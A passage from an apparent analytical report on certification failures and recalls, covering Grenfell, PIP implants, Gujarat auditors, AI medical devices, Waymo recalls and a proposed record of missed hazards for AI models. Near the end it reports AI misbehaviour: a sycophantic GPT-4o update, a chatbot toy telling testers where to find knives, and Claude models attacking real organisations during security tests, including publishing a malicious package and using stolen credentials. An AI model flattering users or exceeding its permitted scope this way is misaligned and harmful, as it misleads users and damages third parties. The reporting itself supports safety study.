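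The laboratory may have measured the exhaust correctly, but the Volkswagen case is still a wrong pass because US law prohibits the software the cars used. A coder who suspects this kind of cheating should therefore not accept a passed re-test under the original conditions as proof that a product met the requirements.

### PIP and its notified body

The French implant maker PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body (Taylor Wessing, 2017). TÜV assessed PIP's quality system, and PIP's documents described implants filled with medical-grade silicone. In 2010, the implants were found to contain industrial silicone instead (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017).

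TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that staff had hidden the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

Even a laboratory test might not have caught PIP if the company had chosen which implant to submit. An inspector who arrived unannounced could have taken one from the production line, or compared the company's gel purchases with its output. A factory that buys enough approved gel for 1,000 implants and sells 5,000 must be filling the rest with something else.

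Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV. CMS reports that the German courts dismissed her claim, that an appeal court upheld the dismissal, and that Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what patients could expect of a notified body. In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take the steps needed to find out.

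*Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the court saw the notified body's role as protecting the end user, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from that body. Their answers differed. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent.

The EU court's rule gave patients little protection against a maker like PIP. An assessor had to investigate only once it had evidence of a problem, and PIP was hiding that evidence. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation addresses this weakness by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

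### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in June 2017 killed 72 people. Flames spread quickly over the building mainly because its outer panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that fed the fire, between two thin sheets of aluminium. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Grenfell Tower Inquiry, 2024) reconstructs how Arconic, which made the panels and sold them as Reynobond 55 PE, obtained a certificate for them.

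Builders could rivet a flat panel to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, fold it into a "cassette" and hang it on rails. In December 2004 the French testing institute CSTB tested both forms for Arconic. The riveted panel achieved European fire class B. The cassette released so much heat that the laboratory stopped the test after 850 seconds and gave the cassette no class. Arconic treated this as a rogue result, did not repeat the test at the time and told customers that the product was class B in either form.

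The result for the riveted panel was doubtful too. In an internal email in 2016, Claude Wehrle of Arconic wrote of "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not establish what Arconic had done, partly because Wehrle declined to give evidence. It found that the test panel had an air gap of at least 50 mm behind it, whereas later tests used a more realistic 20 mm. It concluded that the test was probably unrepresentative.

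Arconic then applied to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier whose approval it needed to sell panels for British housing. On its form, the BBA asked for all relevant data from the previous three years, a request that covered both French tests. For fire performance, Arconic listed only tests on a version with a fire-retardant core. When the BBA asked for results on the ordinary version, Arconic sent the riveted test and withheld the cassette test, although its contract required it to disclose all test data. The Inquiry found that the concealment was deliberate and dishonest.

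The BBA also missed clear warnings. The French report stated that class B applied only to the riveted form. The BBA had separate structural evidence on both forms, so it knew that builders would use cassettes. It still agreed to certify the panel as a general product, without specifying how builders would fix it. One BBA manager told the Inquiry that clients decided what the BBA would assess, unless it had good reason to object. The Inquiry blamed the BBA's incompetence and its willingness to accommodate customers, as well as Arconic's dishonesty.

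The BBA might have uncovered the failed test by asking CSTB, the French laboratory, for a list of every fire test it had run on the panel, including any it had stopped. The BBA could have asked for this because both belonged to a group of certifiers that accepted one another's data.

The certificate, issued in January 2008, stayed in use as the evidence against it grew. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that the cassette failed again in 2011. Tests in 2013 put the riveted panel in class C and the cassette in class E, and in early 2014 Arconic downgraded both to E and told its sales teams to stop using the B grade. That April, its British salesperson sent the old certificate to the team refurbishing Grenfell Tower. The BBA's contract required Arconic to report new information about the panels, so the BBA relied on Arconic for updates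 even though the company had withheld the first failure.

The Inquiry also found dishonesty over insulation. Celotex passed a 2014 fire test of its RS5000 insulation after adding fire-resisting boards at critical points, and did not disclose the boards in its marketing. According to NZ Herald, the Inquiry's chairman said the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, "was complicit in that strategy". Another maker, Kingspan, kept relying on a 2005 test of its K15 insulation without disclosing that it had changed the product in 2006.

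### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in India gives better evidence of how common leniency is than disasters can. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to have an outside auditing firm measure their air and water pollution each year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

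Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Of 473 plants, they randomly assigned about half to a group with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
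- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to re-measure pollution at plants in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. Most of the readings (73%) were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

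| All pollutants | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly above the limit, according to re-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the limit that auditors reported as within it, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| **Estimated miss rate** | **65%** | **14%** |

The old system's miss rate is 28.8 ÷ 44.3, or 65%. Recall records can't yield this figure, but the experiment can, because the colleges re-measured plants whether or not the auditor had passed them. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since the calculation subtracts any false alarms from the false passes. The plants re-checked under the old system were also not a random sample, so the 65% may not hold for the whole state.

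Plants knew when the auditors would come, so some may have run their filters only for the visit. This could explain part of the gap between audits and re-checks. But plants in the reformed group also knew the dates, and their gap was much smaller. The improvement didn't come simply from using more honest audit firms, because firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group.

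The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate audits gave those plants the strongest reason to clean up.

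### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, central payment and re-checks separately, so they introduced all three together, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay came a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but it started at every reformed plant at once, so something else that changed that year may also have contributed.

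A later behavioural experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separated the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. Auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence suggested poor practices, but not when it had only paid them. The chosen auditors did not believe that the supplier was better, so they seem to have been returning a favour. An experiment cannot reproduce years of dependence on a large client, but this one suggests that taking away a maker's choice of assessor may prevent much of the leniency even if the maker still pays.

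Evidence from Italy is harder to interpret. A 2011 law replaced municipalities' choice of auditor with a random draw, starting in December 2012. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that the share of auditors reappointed by the same municipality fell from 57% to 0.3%. Reported budget surpluses also shrank, which they interpret as a sign of more honest accounting. They also compared the first digits of the municipalities' figures with the pattern that genuine figures tend to follow. After the reform, the match improved in central and southern Italy, but not in the country as a whole.

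Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied the same reform and found that surpluses and debt repayments improved, helped by higher tax capacity. Both studies conclude that independence helps, although their budget results are opposite. A smaller surplus could mean more honest accounts, while better management could explain a larger one. Independent re-checks of the accounts, like those in Gujarat, would help distinguish the two. Vannutelli also found larger improvements where auditors had more expertise, so a random draw will work better if everyone in the pool is competent.

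In January 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random, paying them set fees and re-checking their work, according to 3ie (2019). India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, TaxTMI reports. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India will also need pooled fees and repeat audits to prevent leniency.

Replacing a few bad assessors may not be enough where clients choose and pay their assessors. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites research by Coglianese and Giles on 95 carbon-offset projects that earlier studies had found to overstate their climate benefits. Of the auditors approved by the registry Verra and still active in December 2024, 64% had validated at least one of these projects, so the problem was not confined to a few firms. The figure doesn't measure how often auditors miss problems, because the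 researchers chose projects with known problems and a busy auditor is more likely to have validated at least one.

### Laboratories that falsify results

Some laboratories are not just lenient but invent their results. In January 2026, CPSC withdrew accreditation from four laboratories in China (CPSC, 2026). It found that they had issued unreliable or falsified reports, hidden the loss of another accreditation, or certified products that later failed independent tests. One of them, Shenzhen GTT Testing, had submitted falsified reports and moved without disclosing it, according to Legal Newsline. In another case, CPSC found that a laboratory had fraudulently used a different laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 reports over about ten years. A buyer could catch this kind of fraud by asking the laboratory named on a report whether it issued the report.

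The FDA has found copied data in applications for medical devices. Mezher (2025), in *FDA admonishes Chinese device testing lab for falsified studies, copied data*, reports that the agency sent the testing firm Mid-Link a warning letter in September 2024, wrote again in December, and announced in March 2025 that it would reject all the firm's data until the problems were fixed. According to Lenz (2025), in *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns*, the FDA had noticed matching data in separate reports on whether materials were toxic to cells. Such measurements vary between runs, so a match across studies points to copying.

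A reviewer who reads only one of those reports may see nothing wrong. The FDA can compare reports because applications from many makers come to the same agency. Europe's notified bodies would find this harder unless they shared their files.

Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDA warned of an increase in unreliable data from outside laboratories, which had prevented it from authorising some devices. Devices it approved earlier on data from the same laboratories could be misses, so an analyst should trace every certificate that relied on a discredited laboratory. The number of enforcement actions, like the number of alerts, depends partly on how hard regulators look. A failed re-test does not prove that a laboratory falsified its results, because the maker may have sent it unusually good samples for the original test, as with the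 Chinese fireworks laboratories.

### Signs of cheating

Results that cluster just below a limit are suspicious, but makers also have an honest reason to aim there, because exceeding a requirement costs money. Duflo and colleagues could reject the honest explanation because their re-checks found no similar cluster. A regulator that sees only certificates for products that passed cannot tell cheating from honest design without measuring some of the products again.

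An unexplained change of assessor can mean that a maker is trying assessors until one passes its product, which works even if every assessor is honest. If each assessor independently has a 10% chance of missing a hazard, a maker that can try five of them has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting a hazardous product approved. The true chance will be lower if assessors use similar tests and tend to catch the same hazards. To limit this practice, EU product law requires a maker applying for type examination to declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals.

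Each sign in the table below can have an innocent explanation, so an analyst should check that before alleging fraud.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just under the limit | Makers aim to comply at the lowest cost | Re-measure a random sample and see whether the cluster remains |
| Results are much worse in the field than in the test | The test is gentler than real use | Change a test condition that should not affect the result, and compare rival products |
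| The maker changes assessor without explanation | The new assessor is cheaper, or the rules require rotation | Ask the previous assessor whether it refused the product or raised concerns |
| Separate reports contain identical data | Both reports cite the same test openly | Compare the raw data, test dates and specimen numbers |
| Results are missing for one version of the product | Nobody tested that version | Ask the laboratory for a list of all tests, including those it stopped |

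## Learning from certified products that contain AI

Some products that contain AI already need a certificate before sale, so analysts can study them using the same kinds of records they use for kettles and hip implants. Medical devices have the best records, with enough approvals and recalls to calculate recall rates. Driverless cars have had few recalls, but the makers' reports describe each one in detail. Toys with built-in chatbots also need a certificate, but it covers only the toy's materials and construction, not what the chatbot says.

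### How many AI medical devices have a recall

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, most of them for radiology. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 97% of the 903 devices on the list in August 2024 had been cleared through the 510(k) route, which compares a device with an earlier one. The paper also recorded which devices had been recalled, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used its data to look for what the recalled devices had in common.

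Other researchers got different totals from much the same list. Lee and colleagues matched the list to the FDA's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* and *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) give two other counts.

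| Study | AI devices | Devices with a recall | Recalls counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not reported |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not reported | 162 |

The figures of 182 and 43 differ mainly because Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so a device with three recalls adds three to the total.

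It is harder to explain why one team found 60 recalled devices and the other 43. Lee and colleagues collected their data about three months later, but that explains only part of the gap. Even if all 950 devices had the high first-year recall risk that the study found (3.4%), three months would account for only about eight of the 17 additional recalled devices.

The rest may come from how the teams searched. Lee and colleagues looked up each device in the recall database. Windecker and colleagues collected recalls from the FDA's website along with dozens of other details, and sorted devices into "recalled" and "available for clinical use". Many recalled devices stay in use after a correction, so the team may have counted some of them as available. Comparing the two lists device by device would show whether this happened.

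Both studies suggest that recalls come early. In Lee and colleagues' survival curve, 3.4% of AI devices had a recall within one year of clearance and 8.2% within five. Maisel's figures for all devices cleared between 2003 and 2009 were 1.6% and 7.4%. AI devices had about twice the risk in the first year but only a slightly higher risk over five years. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the pattern fits how software fails. A hip implant may take years to wear out, whereas a program can give wrong results as soon as a hospital connects it to an unfamiliar scanner.

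Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance. That figure overstates how early recalls tend to come, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall.

### What was wrong with the recalled devices

Chen and colleagues sorted 162 recalls by their recorded root cause, which comes mainly from the maker's own investigation. Software design accounted for 42% and device design for 8%. Another 23% were still under investigation.

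Software design causes 42% of recalls among AI devices, 32% among all devices that involve software, with or without AI, and 7% among all cleared devices. Most of the difference between 7% and 42% therefore seems to come from AI devices being software.

The FDA's cause categories can't show how often the AI itself failed, because they don't distinguish an ordinary programming error from a model that performs badly on patients unlike those in its training data. Anyone assigning a cause would have to record both as "software design".

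Descriptions of individual recalls help a little. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* attributes 75% of its 113 recalls to software problems, such as lost scans, scans sent to more than one patient and wrong doses of medication. Other recalls involved a weak battery or a lock that prevented scanning. In one device, badly formulated chemical probes produced false positives, which shows that an AI device can give a wrong result for reasons unrelated to its AI. So the diagnostic or measurement errors that make up the largest category in Lee and colleagues' study, with 109 of the 182 recalls, are not necessarily failures of the AI.

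Usage problems are probably more common than the official recall causes suggest. Makers blamed "use error" for only 2 of the 162 recalls in Chen and colleagues' data. Ren and colleagues instead examined incident reports sent to the FDA and safety notices makers issued in 18 European countries. These described usage problems, such as people using the software in ways the maker had not expected, for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 39% were recalled, compared with 3.6% of the rest.

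After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other factors, a reported usage problem was associated with about 3.3 times the risk of recall. The 95% credible interval, the range in which the true ratio probably lies, runs from 0.97 to 10.7. The link may also be partly circular, because European makers announce corrections through safety notices, and the notice describing the usage problem may concern the same fault as the American recall. Even so, 12 devices out of 43 are enough to justify testing AI devices with ordinary hospital staff before approval, much as Boeing's simulator tests needed ordinary crews facing realistic alerts.

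### Whether a clinical study would have prevented the recalls

Of the 218 devices whose makers stated that they had done no clinical study, 7.8% were recalled, compared with 2.6% of the 505 devices with a study. For another 180 devices, the public documents did not include this information, and 7.2% of those were recalled. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

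The difference in recall rates between devices with and without clinical studies shrinks after adjusting for other factors, so we can't conclude that clinical studies prevent two-thirds of recalls. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The credible intervals, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, largely overlap. The study's main conclusion, that missing information about clinical studies is associated with more recalls, also rests on a lenient test, because Ren and colleagues treated a factor as raising the risk if the probability that it did so was at least 80%.

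Hardware could explain much of the original gap. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with equipment, such as scanners, but only 2.1% of standalone programs. Suppose there are 100 scanners and 100 programs, with recall rates of 12% and 2% whether or not they have been clinically studied. If 80 of the scanners and 20 of the programs have no clinical study, makers will recall 10% of the unstudied products and 4% of the studied ones.

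The maker's size may also matter. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that these companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

The term "clinical study" is also used loosely. Windecker and colleagues found that 259 of the 505 studies had no description of their design, and only 12 were randomised trials. Weak studies may add little protection, so grouping them with good studies would make the good ones look less useful than they are.

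The direct way to settle this is to read each recall and judge whether a study could have revealed the fault. A study in several hospitals might show that a program mismeasures tumours in scans from one brand of machine, but it would not reveal that a later batch of chemical probes was badly made.

### Driverless cars without a certificate for driving

American carmakers certify their vehicles to federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. Those standards were written for cars with human drivers, and they do not test whether a car obeys a police officer or detects a flooded road. States test human drivers separately before licensing them. A driverless car can therefore have a valid federal certificate that does not cover its ability to drive, which is what passengers depend on most.

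NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists recalls of automated driving systems by Cruise and Pony.ai in 2022, Cruise again in 2023, Cruise and Waymo in 2024, and Waymo and Zoox in 2025. Pony.ai's recall covered three vehicles, one of which had hit a traffic sign. The most serious case was in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the person while pulling over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Zoox recalled 270 in May 2025, after the software in one of them wrongly predicted another car's movement and the two vehicles collided. In each case the driving software was at fault, and no federal standard covered its behavior.

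Zoox certified that its robotaxi complied with federal safety standards, but the robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and some of those standards are written for vehicles that have them. NHTSA investigated whether the certification was valid, and in August 2025 gave the company an exemption instead.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has since filed several more recalls.

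| Filed | What the vehicles did | Vehicles | Remedy when filed | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, already installed | Later change |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when they drive | Gap |
| July 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, already installed | Gap |
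| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Gap |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update, already installed | Gap |

In its school-bus, flood and construction-zone recall reports, Waymo left blank the spaces for naming any federal standard that the product breached. "Gap" here refers only to the federal standards, because other laws did cover some of this behaviour. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents in which its cars had broken Texas and Austin traffic law by passing stopped school buses.

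The table adds up to 19,705 recalled vehicles because most of them appear several times. Waymo had fewer than 4,500 vehicles in November 2026. The recalls also don't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, since a fleet can have a good overall record and still handle one situation badly. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus and closed-lane cases, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than humans.

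Tesla's Autopilot raises a different problem because a human is supposed to supervise it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, its largest driver-assistance recall, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had certified that the cars met federal standards, but none of those standards sets requirements for keeping drivers attentive. Tesla sent out an update with extra warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

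### How an update introduced the school-bus fault

Waymo programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, this feature caused no trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

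The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed these events becoming more frequent and traced the cause. They installed a fix in every car between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations.

A coder should record this as a later change, because an update introduced the hazard after the system first went into service. The flood and construction-zone reports, by contrast, both cover software going back to March 2022, and neither lists a particular update as the cause.

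Ordinary test driving would probably have missed the school-bus fault. According to NHTSA's notice opening its investigation, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, they covered 18 million miles in the nine weeks before the fix was complete, with one citation per 1.5 million miles. A 100,000-mile test drive would have had about a 6% chance of producing a citation. The chance of a violation was higher, because police do not see every one, but staging the situation would be a better test. After any change to how the software predicts traffic, testers could have a bus stop in different positions around the car, including some in which the car seems to block the bus.

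### When a remote remedy reaches every car but does not work

Software makes recalls much easier. Waymo owns its cars and updated all of them within 13 days. Owners of ordinary cars have to take them to a dealer for many repairs, and some never do. For vehicle recalls that began in 2024, NHTSA reports an average completion rate of 73%.

But a completed update may not fix the problem. In December 2025, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, despite a request from Texas authorities. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*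 (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy.

These later incidents may have another cause, which NHTSA is also trying to establish. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If so, later changes may have solved the problem. But in a recall database that records only the share of cars repaired, the remedy would have appeared completely successful in November 2025.

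The construction-zone recall followed a similar course. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo then restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

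Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had another 11 incidents in closed lanes. California's motor vehicle department then banned them from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy when it filed the new recall.

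Waymo's reports also show how software faults differ from faults in physical parts. Many of the power banks Anker recalled may have been sound, but Waymo estimated that 100% of its recalled systems had the defect. All the cars run the same software, so seven of them could make the same mistake on the same day.

Testing 100 power banks gives 100 chances to find a bad one, but testing 100 copies of the same driving software on the same empty road gives little more information than testing one. A tester learns more by putting one copy through 100 different situations, such as roadworks at night, knocked-over cones, or an officer who steps behind a van. Something similar to the last example happened before Waymo's police-signal recall. A car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from it, and a collision followed.

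### Fixes that never become recalls

A maker that can repair a product remotely may do so without telling anyone that the product was dangerous. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Before the filing, Topka had asked the company whether it had developed a fix and, if so, planned to file a recall. An analyst might never learn of such a repair if no regulator asked about it.

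The same problem affects medical devices. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls. Such updates may be common, since *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 45% of radiology AI devices had received a new software version. Most of those updates were probably routine improvements, but some may have removed hazards. A low recall rate for AI devices could therefore mean that the devices are safe, or that their makers fix hazards without labelling the fixes as recalls.

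Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring makers to log every release, with its date, its reason and any hazard it removed. The log would also help answer the second of the six questions for coding a recall, whether a valid certificate existed for the version involved. For software, a model name is not enough to answer this, because the program may change within days of passing a test.

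### Toys with chatbots

In November 2025 the American consumer group US PIRG published tests of several toys that hold conversations with children. The worst results came from FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy took the bear off the market. Within weeks the company was selling it again, saying it had reviewed and strengthened its safeguards.

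In the United States, toys for young children need a certificate based on tests by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts. The main standard, ASTM F963, covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, flammability, toxic chemicals and batteries. It limits how loud a toy may be but has no test for what the toy says. European toy standards have been similar. The AI teddy bear Kumma could therefore have passed every required test and still told a child how to light a match.

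If FoloToy had a valid certificate for the bear, the case shows a gap in the requirements. It might also involve a change made after certification. A chatbot toy usually sends the child's words to a model on a remote server, and the maker can switch models without altering the toy. A laboratory that examined only the bear itself could not know which model would answer the child six months later.

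European lawmakers have begun to close the gap with a toy regulation, adopted in 2025, that requires makers of digitally connected toys to consider risks to children's mental health in their safety assessments. The regulation will apply from August 2030, but it leaves the difficult work of writing the tests to others. A laboratory can use a simple cylinder to check whether a small part fits in a child's throat, but to check a chatbot it would need to hold long conversations on many subjects and repeat them whenever the maker changed the model.

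## Building a record of missed hazards for AI models

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Months later, the Kumma bear, which ran on GPT-4o, told testers how to light matches. No official recall database covers AI models, so an analyst studying how often developers' safety assessments miss hazards has to build a record from what developers, outside testers and journalists publish.

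### What takes the place of certificates and recalls

| Product record | Nearest equivalent for AI models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The developer's dated safety conclusion, in a system card or risk report | One conclusion may cover several models |
| Approved product | A release or update covered by such a conclusion | A model can change while keeping its name |
| Recall | A rollback, withdrawal, restriction or published correction, made because of a hazard | Developers can fix a model without announcing it |
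| Re-test | The same version run through a new test | The developer controls access to old versions |
| Number approved | The number of releases with a safety conclusion | Developers don't publish conclusions for every update |

A single safety conclusion can cover more than one AI model. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, notes that Anthropic also applied this assessment to future models within a stated scope. The conclusion therefore extended to models not yet built, whereas a type certificate covers faithful copies of one specimen. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased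 Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so a model may have a system card and also be covered by one or more risk reports. An analyst has to pick one kind of document as the unit of the record and use it throughout.

Involving an outside evaluator does not necessarily make a developer's conclusion a third-party certificate. When METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

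The four events that stand in for a recall also differ in how much they change. A rollback restores an earlier version, a withdrawal removes the model from use, and a restriction limits who can use it or for what. A published correction may change only what the developer says about the model. Developers also retire models to save money, so a withdrawal belongs in the record only if a hazard prompted it.

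For each case, the coder asks what the developer claimed beforehand, what happened, whether an evaluation covered the problem, and which kind of miss it was.

### Two chatbot updates that went wrong

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

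OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the review. The offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

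The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The case therefore also resembles the products in which safe parts interact dangerously.

This case fits "gap in the requirements" better than "wrong pass." A coder might choose "wrong pass" because OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but that guideline was as general as the toy directive's rule on strangulation, and no test made it specific. The update had its own review, so a coder should judge that review. Measured against the original release of GPT-4o in 2024, the case would be a "later change."

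A strict count would leave out the best-documented rollback of an AI model. Although the update passed an internal assessment, it apparently had no public safety conclusion. OpenAI describes its safety testing in public system cards only for "big new launches", and it did not announce this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

A case from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the same problem. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that feeds material to the bot, not the underlying language model. The update had been live for about 16 hours. If that is right, the fault came from a later change that an evaluation of the model alone would not have revealed. xAI had also published no system card for the Grok model then in use, so there was no published conclusion for the incident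 to disprove. The case is useful for studying how hazards arise, but it cannot count as evidence against a certificate.

### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the logs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

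Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

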